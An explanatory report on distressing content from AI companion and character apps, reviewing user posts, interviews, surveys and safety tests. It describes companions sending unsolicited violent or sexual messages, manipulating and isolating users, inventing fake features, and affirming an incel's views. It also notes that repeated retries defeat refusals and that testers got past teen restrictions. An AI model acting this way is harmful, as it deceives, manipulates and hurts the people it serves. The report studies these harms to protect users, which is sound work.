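# Protecting users of AI companion and character apps from violent and distressing generated content

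## What are AI companion and character apps, and what content is at issue?

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company offers as a friend, partner or confidant. It stores what the user tells it and maintains a relationship over weeks or years. A character app lets people chat or role-play with many invented characters, most of them created by other users. Both use a large language model to write what the companion or character says. The model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue any text it receives. Some of what it writes is violent, sexual or cruel, often without the user having asked for it.

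The companion app industry is young. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 16 active apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025.

### Companions, characters and assistants

Replika comes closest to the popular picture of a companion app. Each user answers a long questionnaire about their wishes and mental health, then creates a single companion, which appears as an animated figure in its own room. Rauh and colleagues point out that a diary and an elaborate memory add to the illusion that the figure stays active while the app is closed. Nomi also centres on one relationship, though subscribers can create more companions, and it has no games or levels. Kindroid belongs in the same group and, like Replika, charges for features such as better memory, unlimited messages and sexual content. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner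 and Chinn (2026) treat such charges as the defining feature of this type of app, in which the relationship is the product.

On Character.AI, Chai and Chub AI, users can start with a character that a stranger wrote. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Character.AI has over 20 million active users and 18 million characters, including real celebrities, figures from films and games, and original inventions. The company is in bankruptcy, but its notice *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer that plans to keep the app running, subject to court approval. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) quotes slogans that illustrate the contrast between companion and character apps. Replika is "The AI companion who cares", while PolyBuzz, a character app, advertises "over 20 million characters".

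Many people treat general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude as a friend or lover, though these assistants have other purposes. In a Reddit community for people with AI partners, *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) puts ChatGPT's share at 36.7%, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. One forum does not represent all users, but *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 68% used general-purpose AI, and 5% used AI designed for companionship.

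Companion apps and character apps overlap. Rauh and colleagues set out to study apps with a single companion, but widened their scope because most self-described companion apps offered several characters. Researchers also define companions differently. *What Parents Can See* (2026) counts as dedicated companion apps those whose "primary purpose is companionship or social, emotional, or sexual chat". In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) include any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. The definition affects estimates of how common companions are, and so does the period a survey covers. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 20.2% of the sample had tried a companion on a platform like Replika or Character.AI. That is much higher than 5%, but the question covered lifetime use, and nearly a third of those who said yes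 had used such a platform only once or twice.

Support, romance and knowledge are the most frequent kinds of interaction in *Frictionless Love* (2026). Kieserman and colleagues read 2,078 Reddit posts from Character.AI communities and found people who used characters to get past writer's block, to continue a favourite series, or to feel what it might be like to have a loving parent or partner. One person replayed situations that had set off episodes of mental illness, because nobody could get hurt in the app, and called this an important part of recovery. These accounts come from people who chose to post, so they are weak evidence about the average user. Still, someone rehearsing a painful scene needs the chatbot to play the painful part, and would lose this if a provider removed all such scenes. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common in these posts than complaints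 about too much.

### How a reply comes about

Suppose a user opens a chat with a character who is a retired sea captain and types "I'm home." Before each reply, the app assembles a much longer text that includes the user's message and sends it all to the model.

The character card, which describes who the captain is, how he speaks and how he relates to the user, goes at the top of the model's prompt. On a character app, another user has normally written the card, while on a companion app the user fills in most of it by choosing traits or typing a backstory. SillyTavern is a program that hobbyists use to run characters on a model of their choice. According to *Character Design*, part of its documentation, the program sends the character's name, description, personality and scenario to the model with every request. It inserts the character's opening message only once, at the start of the chat,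 and keeps sample dialogue only as long as there is room.

An author can leave much of this blank. According to Kieserman and colleagues, Character.AI requires only a name and a greeting, so the model may have to fill in the rest of the personality from its training. Users also may not see the text that the model is given. Janitor AI, another character app, tells authors in *The Basics* that the bot does not use the biography on a character's public page. Someone who reads the captain's biography may therefore not know how the text given to the model describes his temper.

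The model receives the card first, then as much of the conversation so far as fits. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In an example from SillyTavern, a card of 1,000 tokens takes up about half of a 2,048-token limit. Since a decent reply runs to 200 or 300 tokens, the model has room for only about three exchanges of history. Current models can take in far more, but several years of conversation can still exceed their limits. When that happens, the oldest messages drop out while the card stays. If a user once asked the captain never to joke about drowning, the model may lose that request but still have the card's description of the captain's taste for shipwrecks.

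Stored memory is meant to fill this gap. The app saves facts or summaries from earlier chats separately and adds some of them to the text it sends to the model. The provider decides how this works and what it costs, and better memory is one benefit of a paid subscription.

The assembled text then goes to a language model, which the app's company may not have built. In late 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required four companies to explain how their services worked between July and September of that year. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports their answers, which eSafety did not test. About a third of Character.AI's models were its own. Roughly half were commercial models that had already been fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, chosen set of examples), and the rest came from online communities where people adapt and share models. Two thirds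 of Nomi's were unmodified commercial models. Chub AI used only community models, and had itself fine-tuned just over half of them further. These shares are based on the number of models, including some used for side tasks such as producing speech, so they do not show which model wrote most of the messages. A company that uses someone else's model may not know what text it was trained on, but can still train it further and filter its inputs and outputs.

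Character.AI, Chai and Nomi also told eSafety that they fine-tuned models on their users' past chats. Some of the Reddit users in Kieserman and colleagues' material had suspected this and wondered who was teaching the characters such strange tastes. They were partly right, since what one person writes in a role-play can affect what a stranger receives after the next round of training. Character.AI and Chai said that they screen chats before training on them, but the published answers cover child sexual abuse material, self-harm and pornography, not ordinary violence and cruelty.

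Finally, the model generates the captain's reply one token at a time, choosing each partly at random, so the same text can lead to a warm greeting on one try and a cold one on the next. Many apps have a retry button for this reason. Filters may check the user's message, the reply, or both.

Four parties shape what a character says. The model's maker chose the training texts. The app provider chose the model and controls the fine-tuning, memory and filters. The character's author supplied its personality, and the user picked the character and steers it with each message. When a character says something nasty, people disagree about who is to blame. Kieserman and colleagues found Reddit users blaming the platform, the character's author or the person chatting, and some character authors put a disclaimer in the greeting saying that they cannot fully control what the character will say.

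That disclaimer is honest, but the provider can hardly make the same one, because only the provider can change what happens between the character card and the user's screen. Users have less control over a companion than it seems. One of the 20 long-term users whom Eom and colleagues interviewed had a Nomi companion to help with working through emotions. After a couple of weeks, it developed a sexual fixation that the user had not wanted. The user tried the company's support and every trick on the forums but couldn't stop it, and deleted the companion two or three weeks later.

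### What makes content distressing

In the rest of this report, "distressing content" means generated text, images or sound that upset or frighten the person who receives them, whether or not they break a rule. This definition is broad, and much of the content it covers needs no remedy. What a provider should do depends on whether the user wanted the content, the source of the distress, and the laws that apply.

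Unsolicited content is violent, sexual or cruel output that the user neither asked for nor led up to. For example, a user describes a dull day at the office and the companion replies with a threat. Eom and colleagues call unsolicited content the most pervasive harm in their interviews, and it happened to people who were writing fiction, sorting out their feelings or just chatting. The same words can also appear in content that the user requested. Kieserman and colleagues examined the 1,468 most popular Character.AI characters and found that 22% had descriptions that included violence and 8% featured the mafia or another criminal gang. The researchers didn't read conversations, so these figures reflect what the characters' creators had in mind rather than what the model wrote. Still, these characters are so popular that some users probably welcome the threats they receive.

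Some content is harmful in itself. A detailed account of an injury, for example, can sicken even a stranger who reads it. Other content causes relational harm, which works through the user's relationship with the companion, by control, manipulation, dismissal or simulated betrayal. "You don't need your friends, you have me" may help to cut someone off from other people when it comes from a companion they talk to every night, though it would be harmless as a line in a novel. Knox and colleagues use a jealous companion of this sort to explain what they mean by harm. Users sometimes ask for this kind of content. The descriptions of 18% of the popular characters included an unhealthy attachment, with words such as "jealous", "obsessive" and "overprotective".

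Content can also be sorted by its legal status. Some is unlawful for everyone. In Australia, for example, sexual material about children is illegal even if it is only machine-generated text. Pornography and high-impact violence are lawful there for adults, but industry codes require services to keep them from anyone under 18. Other countries draw these lines differently. Other content is lawful but still upsetting, such as a companion's message on the user's birthday saying that it has grown bored. Relational harm will mostly fall into this last group, which a filter built around legal categories would miss.

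Horror stories are hard to judge. Suppose a user asks the sea captain for a frightening tale. The text is distressing, but the user asked for it, so a provider that blocked it would protect nobody. Twenty messages later the captain abandons the story, addresses the user by name, mentions the street they once told him they live on, and says that someone is standing outside. This remark contains no blood and may be the mildest in the conversation, but the user asked for a frightening story and did not ask to become its target. Whether the remark is acceptable depends partly on whether the user led up to it, and partly on the user, since some horror fans would be delighted and others would be too frightened to sleep. If the user is fourteen, even the original story may have been too much, depending on how graphic it was. A list of forbidden words cannot settle such a case. Chai made a related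 point to eSafety when it called sentiment analysis, which scores the emotional tone of a text, technically inappropriate for fiction. Chai looks instead at what the user is trying to do.

### A bad feeling, a risk and a harm

Eom and colleagues, who build on earlier research about children online, grade negative experiences by how close they come to actual harm. The mildest is a bad feeling that does no injury, such as irritation at a clumsy app. A risk of harm is a condition that may injure someone in time, such as growing dependence on the companion or increasing difficulty telling what is real. A realised harm has already happened. One interviewee had lasting nightmares after companions brought up sexual violence without warning, and others grieved when an update changed or removed a companion they knew. The researchers also include distress caused by safety systems in this category.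 For example, one user felt stigmatised when a sensitive topic triggered a change of tone and a badge at the bottom of the screen.

All 20 interviewees were sustained users recruited from Reddit communities about AI companionship, so the sample leaves out most people who quit after a bad experience. The interviews can identify kinds of harm but not how common they are. Surveys can measure how common negative experiences are, but they reveal less about the harm involved. eSafety reports that 47% of Australian children who had used an AI companion or assistant had felt something negative because of it, and 85% something positive, but an unknown share of those negative feelings passed quickly.

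Knox and colleagues use a different test, under which a companion harms people if it leaves them worse off overall than they would be with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison sets a higher standard. Suppose a companion has, on balance, made a user's lonely year easier, but an unprompted scene gave them nightmares. The user may be better off than with no companion, but they are worse off than with one that gave the same comfort without the scene, so the provider cannot use that comfort as an excuse.

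## What do users report, and what do tests find?

Nobody outside the companies can read a random sample of companion chats, so researchers rely on conversations that users choose to post, interviews, surveys, and tests in which the researchers pose as users. Violent, sexual or cruel replies appear in nearly all of this material. The headline figures range from about 2% to over 90%, mostly because researchers count different things.

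### What Replika users have posted

The largest collection of users' own material comes from r/replika, a Reddit forum. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) downloaded the forum's public posts from March 2017 to March 2023 and extracted the text from the screenshots. This gave them 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users, most only a few exchanges long, each paired with the user's post about it. Two researchers coded 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts by hand, drawing up a list of harmful behaviours as they went. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then coded the rest using the same definitions.

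In all, 29.3% of the excerpts contained something harmful from Replika. The taxonomy has six categories and 13 specific behaviours.

| Category | Share of harmful excerpts | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct (16.3%), antisocial acts such as theft or cruelty to animals (10%), physical aggression (8%) |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard (13.2%), control (6.2%), manipulation (3.5%), infidelity (3%) |
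| False or misleading information | 18.7% | False claims about the world or about the chatbot itself |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Insults and hostility (6.4%), biased opinions (3%) |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Drugs, alcohol and smoking (4.5%), self-harm and suicide (2.9%) |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Spying on the user, or hinting at it |

Nearly half of the top line, which appears to be about violence, is sexual content. Physical aggression accounts for 825 excerpts, about 2.3% of everything the researchers collected. That count includes cases where Replika only made light of violence, as when a user asked about hitting a brother with a belt and Replika did not object. Most of the aggression came up in role-play. In one scene, the user typed only that they had fallen to the ground, and Replika responded by shooting them in the head, which evidently shocked the user.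 Other users tried to provoke aggression, and a popular challenge on the forum was to hand Replika a virtual gun or knife and see what it would do.

Relational transgression makes up a quarter of the harmful excerpts, and much of it contains no offensive words. One user wrote that their daughter was being bullied, and Replika replied that it was Monday and time to get back to work.

Zhang and colleagues also sort the cases by who began the harmful behaviour and how directly Replika took part. Replika is a perpetrator when it starts the behaviour and carries it out, for instance by insulting someone unprompted. It is an instigator when it introduces the behaviour and tries to draw the user in, as when it entered a role-play scene carrying beer and cocaine. If the user starts the behaviour, Replika is a facilitator when it joins in or helps, and an enabler when it approves, jokes or lets it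 pass. The researchers argue that the first two roles call for better training data and moderation, while the last two call for a way to detect where the user is taking the conversation.

Unsolicited content falls under two of the paper's four roles, perpetrator and instigator. The paper gives examples of each role but no counts, so we can't tell from it how much of the material was unsolicited.

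The 29.3% describes excerpts that users chose to post, not all of Replika's messages. People post exchanges they find funny, touching or alarming, and leave out ordinary chat. The researchers also counted potential harm, where the user showed no sign of being upset. GPT-4o may have been stricter than the human coders, who found harm in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts (about 23%), while GPT-4o found it in nearly 30% of the rest. The posts end in early 2023, so they are weak evidence about the models that companion apps use today.

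Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026), in *AICompanionBench*, returned to the same forum to build a set of real, labelled conversations for testing classifiers. They collected 43,851 snippets posted between January 2021 and January 2026. Three language models screened all of them, and at least two models flagged 8,666 snippets, or about 20%. Three more models then checked those. The researchers kept the 1,595 conversations that four of the six models had flagged as unsafe, because these were uncertain, and added 700 that at least five had flagged. After cleaning, 2,123 remained, and one trained annotator labelled each as either one of eight kinds of harm, including physical aggression, or no harm.

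About 48% of the final set is sexual, while self-harm and manipulation are rare. A conversation could enter the set only if several models had flagged it, and models tend to miss subtle manipulation, so it is hard to accept Ren and colleagues' suggestion that this imbalance reflects how common each problem is in real life. The 48% also doesn't measure unwanted sexual content, because a conversation counts as unsafe whether the companion raised the topic or the user raised it and the companion followed.

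The dataset is valuable for comparing classifiers, but less useful than it looks for measuring violence. It also doesn't independently confirm the earlier taxonomy, because the two collections cover the same forum and overlap by more than two years.

### What long-term users say

Interviews can show what led up to a reply and how it affected the user, which screenshots rarely do. Eom and colleagues call unsolicited content the most pervasive harm in their November 2025 interviews, though this is a judgement based on 20 interviews, not a measured rate. The interviewee who deleted a Nomi companion over its sexual fixation also described unwanted sexual content on several other platforms. Another interviewee's companions invented hidden storylines and said the user had "unlocked" secret features that did not exist.

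Some interviewees also described what happened when users complained. One said a lead developer would tell people on the company's forum that they must have said something the AI picked up on. Another said a Replika moderator suggested they had probably tried to jailbreak the companion, meaning trick it into ignoring its restrictions. A third said they left Nomi because its team had become confrontational with anyone who raised a problem. We don't have the companies' accounts of these events. Complaints handled this way are unlikely to appear in anyone's statistics.

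Both sides of such a dispute may be sincere, because stored memories and old messages affect the model's output as well as the latest message. A user who once mentioned a nightmare in passing might find it turned into a scene months later, and could reasonably say they never asked for it. Settling the dispute would require checking all the text the model received, which only the provider can do.

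One interviewee reported that when the app refused to write something, pressing the retry button four or five times often produced it, and the app was less likely to refuse afterwards. This person had asked for the content, so it does not count as unsolicited. The account still matters for testing, because a tester who stops at the first refusal will find an app safer than a persistent teenager would.

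### What children report

eSafety's figures on children's feelings come from a much larger survey. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 in February and early March 2026. About 78% had used an AI assistant and 8% had ever used an AI companion. Character.AI was the most common companion, at 5%.

Of the 1,539 children who had used either kind of tool, 20% reported at least one bad experience from a list the researchers gave them. The most common was controlling behavior (13%), which included the AI trying to keep them talking when they wanted to stop (8%), suggesting that nobody else really understood them (5%), and saying it was jealous of their friends or family (3%). Children also reported that the AI had shared hateful remarks about a group of people (9%), bullied or insulted them personally (6%), or given them harmful advice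 (6%), though these groups may overlap. Among those aged 13 to 17, 7% had received nude or sexual images or had a sexual chat, but the researchers do not know how many of them had asked for it.

No survey question covered violent scenes or threats. The closest items were about an AI suggesting that it was fine to do something that might upset or hurt someone else (4%), or asking the child to do something that felt uncomfortable or unsafe (3%). The finding that 47% had felt something negative is less worrying than it sounds, because many of them had simply been confused. Confusion was the most common complaint, at 36% of all users, while 14% had felt unsafe or uncomfortable.

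A larger problem is that these percentages, like most published figures on exposure, mix companions with general assistants. Roughly 156 of the children had used a companion, and about 308 had one of the bad experiences. Even if every companion user was among those 308, around half of the affected children had never used a companion. The 20% figure may describe ChatGPT, which 70% of all the children had used, better than it describes Character.AI.

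Pooling companion users with other children can also hide a serious problem. If 60% of companion users and 15.5% of the other children had had a bad experience, the total would still be 20%. There were too few companion users for the researchers to say much about them separately. They found that sexually diverse teenagers, who use companions more than others, reported bad experiences about twice as often as their straight peers (31% against 16%), but this is based on 86 teenagers.

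The children were recruited through their parents from an online panel, and some may not have reported apps they were hiding at home. The survey closed five days before new Australian rules on age-restricted material took effect for AI services, so repeating it could show whether those rules changed anything.

### What testers get the apps to write

Tests avoid the problem of who chooses to post. The researcher decides what to say to the app and records every reply.

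The broadest test is *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025), which covers 16 popular character platforms, including Character.AI, Janitor AI, PolyBuzz and Chub AI. On each platform, the researchers picked the 100 most popular characters and 100 others at random. They asked each group 5,000 questions, 50 per character, opening a new chat each time. They used the harder questions from SALAD-Bench, an existing collection for testing language models. A separate model rated every answer from 1 to 5, with 3 or higher counted as unsafe.

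The platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, against 17.7% for ordinary language models. This large gap suggests that something in the way the platforms choose, train or instruct their models makes unsafe answers more likely. However, the results are only weak evidence about violent scenes. The 16 categories include toxic content, dangerous information, fraud and risky financial practices, but none is called violence. Each chat also consists of one question asked twice, so the test cannot show whether a character would threaten a user without being asked. Wei and colleagues point out that unsafe answers are not always bad in fiction, and that a world with only inoffensive characters would lack depth.

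Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested Replika in conditions closer to ordinary use. They wrote profiles of nine simulated users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or an incel identity (incels are men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, and some of their online communities are openly hostile to women). A clinical psychologist reviewed the profiles. Google's Gemini model then played each user in a paid Replika account. It began with 40 exchanges about family, work and hobbies, because a companion may behave differently once it has some history with a person, and then went through a series of risky scenarios of up to 15 turns each.

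Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. In the "violent fantasy" scenario, the figure was 31.2%, one of very few published numbers for violence on a companion app. Only one simulated user, a young incel named Alex, went through that scenario, and the percentage matches five harmful replies out of 16. Five out of 16 would fit a true rate anywhere between about 11% and 59% even if the replies were independent, which replies in one conversation are not.

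The five replies were probably not violent, either. In the paper's example, Alex says that men like him get left behind because of women's nature, and Replika answers that he seems to have found a sense of certainty in this idea. The reply is harmful because it goes along with him, but Alex would not have found it distressing, and a classifier for graphic violence would not have flagged it. The risky sexual role-play scenario, which all nine simulated users tried, may be a better guide to violent content. In that scenario, 48.6% of replies were harmful, and the problems included Replika continuing violent role-play when it could have stopped.

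Replika consistently agreed with users in Juneja and Lomidze's study, which classed 90.9% of its replies as supportive or mirroring and only 1.4% as refusing or setting a limit. Anger was rare. Reddit users, in contrast, reported that Replika insulted them and shot them in chat. The app had changed in the meantime, but the method also matters, because people post screenshots when their companion becomes hostile and seldom when it agrees too much.

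The researchers repeated the test on Character.AI and found 35.7% of replies harmful. They chose two neutral characters, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, rather than the bullies and toxic partners the app also offers, so characters written to be cruel cannot explain the result.

GPT-5 did the labelling in both tests. Its labels matched human labels on 86.8% of a sample of 250 Replika exchanges, but if about 15% of the sample was harmful, labelling every reply harmless would have matched around 85%. The ranking of the scenarios is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

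Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, tested Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other apps together with specialists from Stanford's medical school. In *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), it concluded that nobody under 18 should use them. Its *Social AI Companions* reports that testers easily reached sexual role-play, even with Character.AI's restrictions for teenagers switched on, and obtained instructions for finding weapons and drugs. Expert tests like these show that a safeguard can fail, which is reason enough to fix it, but not how often it fails for teenagers who aren't trying to get round it. Character.AI has since closed its chats to Australian users under 18, so the restrictions that failed in testing no longer apply to them.

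The newer *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (October 2026) simulates conversations with people in crisis and classes five or more red flags in a conversation as high-intensity harm. Replika reached that level in 76.7% of trials. Three Character.AI characters, a friend, a bully and a therapist, reached it in 85.0%, 86.7% and 92.5%. The bully did only slightly worse than the friend, and the therapist did worst, so a character's label gives users little idea of what to expect. General assistants ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82.5% for Grok 4.3. Some assistants are evidently no safer in a crisis than a companion app, but the 10% result shows that the companion apps' high rates are avoidable.

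### Why the numbers cannot be compared

The three figures for Replika do not conflict, because they measure different things. The 29.3% is a share of posted excerpts, the 15.2% is a share of replies to simulated users at risk, and the 76.7% is the share of whole conversations that had at least five red flags. The same app can look mostly safe or mostly dangerous depending on whether a study counts replies or conversations. For example, if 15.2% of replies were harmful and they occurred independently, about three in four 40-reply conversations would contain at least five harmful replies.

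Differences in conversation length also make results harder to compare. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten models that play characters and found an average unsafe rate of 9.8% in one-turn conversations and 28.1% in seven-turn ones. A one-turn test will therefore miss failures that a longer test would catch.

Most of these figures are high partly because Reddit users post striking moments and testers rightly choose the users and topics most likely to cause trouble. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) found that the great majority of the site appears to be fairly harmless fan fiction. But it looked at the characters people publish, and a harmless-looking character can still produce a nasty reply in private. None of this evidence shows how likely an ordinary user is to get an unwanted violent message in a typical session.

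The providers could work this out, but none publishes it. In 2023 *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* reported clear improvements on a safety score that tracks the fraction of words that appear on a list of "not safe for work" terms. Such a score is easy to calculate, but it would miss a frightening message that contains no listed words, such as a sea captain character saying that someone is standing outside the user's house. Character.AI told eSafety that it does prevalence testing, which estimates how common a type of content is, but its published answers give no results.

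Between July and September 2025, Character.AI confirmed that 3,164 user reports about pornography and 642 about self-harm worldwide involved breaches of its rules. Chai confirmed 504 reports about pornography and 28 about self-harm. There is no count for violence because eSafety did not ask about it.

Counts like these are a poor measure of what users see. A message is counted only if it upsets a user, the user finds the reporting button and thinks it worth pressing, and the company agrees that the message broke a rule. In the survey by Herbert and colleagues, 52% of the children did not know whether the tools they used had a reporting option. Nomi received no user reports about pornography in those three months, but some of its users may still have seen unwanted sexual content. If a company improves its reporting button, its count may well rise even as its product gets safer.

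### What a real prevalence figure would require

To produce a useful figure, researchers would first need a narrow definition, such as "replies that threaten or describe serious injury, where the user had neither asked for this nor led up to it". They would then draw a random sample from all of an app's replies, including those in private chats. Reviewers would need the character card, the stored memories and the earlier messages to judge whether the user wanted each reply.

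It is tempting to let a classifier do the counting, but for rare content this goes badly wrong. Let *p* be the true share of harmful replies, *r* the classifier's recall (the share of harmful replies that it catches) and *e* the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. The share it flags is then

*f* = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *e*

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, the classifier catches 90% of those, and it wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 1.09% of all replies, nearly eleven times the true share, and only about one flag in twelve will be right. The formula can be turned round to recover the true share:

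*p* = (*f* − *e*) / (*r* − *e*)

This works only if *e* is known very precisely. If the company believed its classifier wrongly flagged 0.9% of harmless replies when the real figure was 1%, its estimate would be more than double the true value.

People therefore have to read many replies, including ones that the classifier passed. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 harmful replies, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20% either way. Reviewers can read fewer replies if they sample more of those that the classifier scores highly and fewer of the others, then weight the results to correct for this. Low-scoring replies should still make up a fair share of the sample, because quiet threats and emotional blackmail are likely to score low.

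The provider should report the result per user as well as per reply. Even at a rate of one in 1,000 replies, someone who receives 100 replies a day would see such a message every ten days on average. The average could also mislead, since most users might never see one while a few, perhaps those with a particular character or a very long history, see them every night. Separate figures for age groups, model versions and conversation lengths would show such differences. Because people differ in what upsets them, the provider would also have to ask a sample of users whether they had wanted the reply and how it made them feel.

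Privacy is the hardest part. These are some of the most intimate conversations people have, and users may mind a stranger reading them more than they mind an occasional nasty message. Asking for consent would help, but the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, which would skew the sample, though less than relying on Reddit posts does. As a compromise, an independent auditor could work inside the company, read short extracts with names removed, and publish only totals, definitions and error rates. The auditor would still need to read enough of the earlier conversation to judge whether the user had asked for the scene, and reading more would further reduce the user's privacy.

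## Why can the same words hurt more in an intimate conversation, and why do long chats go wrong?

A prevalence figure counts a violent message once, whoever receives it. But a threat from a companion that someone has confided in every night for a year may do more damage than the same threat from a character they met five minutes ago. Testers also find more failures in long conversations than in short ones. If both are true, the users who receive harmful messages most often are also the ones most hurt by them.

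### The argument from intimacy

The argument that closeness makes harmful content worse has four steps:

1. The user tells the companion private things.
2. The user comes to rely on the companion for comfort, company or advice.
3. The user takes what the companion writes as meant for them personally.
4. A threat or cruel remark therefore feels like a betrayal, and hurts more than the same words would from a stranger or in a novel.

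The core of this argument comes from Eom and colleagues, who define intimacy as a connection that affects people and that they may come to rely on. They point out that anyone who relies on a connection can be betrayed by it. On this view, the comfort and the risk come from the same attachment, so a companion can't offer one without the other. Their study starts from this assumption, though, and each step of the argument needs its own evidence.

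Good evidence shows that users tell companions private things. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) summarises research in which users saw companions as non-judgemental, and the companions' affirming replies encouraged them to reveal more, which strengthened the relationship. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after excluding 41 that were purely role-played stories. In 35 of the 114, users talked about their private lives, returning to the subject about 17 times per transcript on average.

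In a month-long experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* also found evidence that companions can create attachment. It adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking versions raised every measure of attachment, even though the quality of the relationship declined over the month. Separation distress rose by about 1.9 percentage points a week across all versions, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Attachment was strongest when the AI was moderately rather than strongly relationship-seeking.

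About a week of regular use may be enough for a bond to form, according to earlier research cited in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a three-week trial that compared Replika with word games.

But not everyone comes to rely on a companion. Nguyen and colleagues' Taxonomy of Relational Risks lists 14 behaviours that may point to overreliance, defined as reliance that is compulsive or exclusive, or that weakens a person's control over their own life. It lists 35 harms separately, because people can rely on a companion without being worse off. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, while a harm appeared in only 10.5%.

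The 63.2% is less alarming than it sounds, because the most widespread behaviour, treating the AI as a genuine companion, could be as mild as asking a character about its life as a spy. Emotional dependence appeared in only 16 of the 114 transcripts. Five transcripts contained 61% of the user messages that showed any of the 14 behaviours. The second step of the argument therefore seems to hold for a minority of users, and very strongly for a few.

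### When the words feel personal

The harms that Nguyen and colleagues found came from 12 people, several of whom clearly took the companion's words personally. One man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it asked for his name. He said he was heartbroken and felt ignored, and told it to pretend to be human for once. He evidently knew he was talking to a machine, but the reply still hurt. Another user felt that a companion was blaming them for the trouble in their relationship, and was sad to be confiding in an AI at all because it felt as if there was nobody else.

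In these cases the companion was cold, critical or inattentive. None of the cases the researchers describe is mainly about a threat of violence, so they support the argument more strongly for relational harm than for violent content.

The links between reliance and harm are also weaker than they look. One of the most frequent pairings in the study was between "emotional dependence", counted as a behaviour, and "dependency", counted as a harm, but the two are nearly the same. People who are already unhappy may also rely more on a companion and be more easily hurt by it, without the reliance causing the hurt. Nguyen and colleagues say their data cannot establish what causes what.

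None of these studies compares how the same words affect people who are close to a companion and people who are not, so they don't test the last step of the argument. Researchers could randomly assign people a warm or neutral companion for several weeks, have both companions send the same mildly unkind message, and compare the reactions.

Without such a test, this step in the argument rests mainly on an analogy with human relationships, where an insult from a partner usually hurts more than one from a passer-by. I expect the same of companions, but closeness could also make the words hurt less. Someone who has used a companion for a year has probably seen it write strange things before, and may simply press retry. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, interviewed a user who had felt uncomfortable with a character because, as a new user, they did not know what to expect.

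### Users who want dark stories

One objection is that users know they are reading fiction, and many want it to be dark. The best evidence for this comes from Kieserman and colleagues, who found that 63% of the most popular Character.AI characters had descriptions that set up an intimate relationship with the user. An imbalance of power, such as between a boss and an assistant, appeared in 26%, and the researchers compare this to a common device in romantic fiction. When a description included violence, the character was more often violent towards the user than the reverse.

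Dark themes were also about twice as common among popular characters as in a random sample, where violence appeared in 12% of the descriptions and unhealthy attachment in 9%. One character, described as obsessive, clingy and willing to kill for the user, had exchanged 38 million messages. Many people evidently look for intimacy and menace together, and a threat may be what they enjoy most in a conversation.

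This shows that intimacy does not make every cruel message worse, but the argument about unsolicited content still holds. Someone who starts a mafia romance has agreed to a story, so a threat that belongs to the story is not a betrayal. Problems start when the companion leaves the story, like the sea captain who mentions the user's real street, or goes further than the user wanted. Some of the Reddit users in Kieserman and colleagues' study complained that characters escalated the sex and violence inappropriately, so choosing a dark character does not mean agreeing to everything it might write.

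Cruelty that a user has chosen can also affect them after the chat ends. Deng and colleagues interviewed one user who had turned to a harsh character to let off steam. Its increasingly toxic replies fuelled the user's anger and stayed in their head, and the user became more likely to answer people bluntly. This is one person's account, and the harsh character may have been a bad choice for someone who was already angry.

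The fourth step therefore needs to be narrower. A cruel message is likely to hurt most when the user relies on the companion and the message falls outside any fiction they have agreed to. If so, a provider can't judge a message only by how violent its words are. It also has to know whether the user is telling a story, asking for help, or both.

### What difference a character's role makes

Deng and colleagues tested whether some kinds of character are riskier than others. They recruited 102 adults in Australia who already used such apps, and rebuilt 500 popular Character.AI characters on their own platform with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Participants chatted daily for a week, then stopped for a week. They used emojis to record their mood at the start of each day's session and after each of two five-minute stretches of chat. The researchers sorted participants into four groups by their initial levels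 of depression, loneliness and social anxiety: 57 were healthy, 12 were mainly anxious, 10 were mildly distressed, and 23 scored high on all three measures.

Mentor and supportive friend characters improved mood in every group. Average mood fell only when the most distressed group chatted with romantic characters, and that 0.12-point drop was not statistically significant. The paper nevertheless calls romantic characters a particularly high-risk choice for vulnerable users. That may be true, but participants picked their own characters, and some interviewees said they chose ones that matched their mood. The distressed users who chose romantic characters may have been the unhappiest to begin with.

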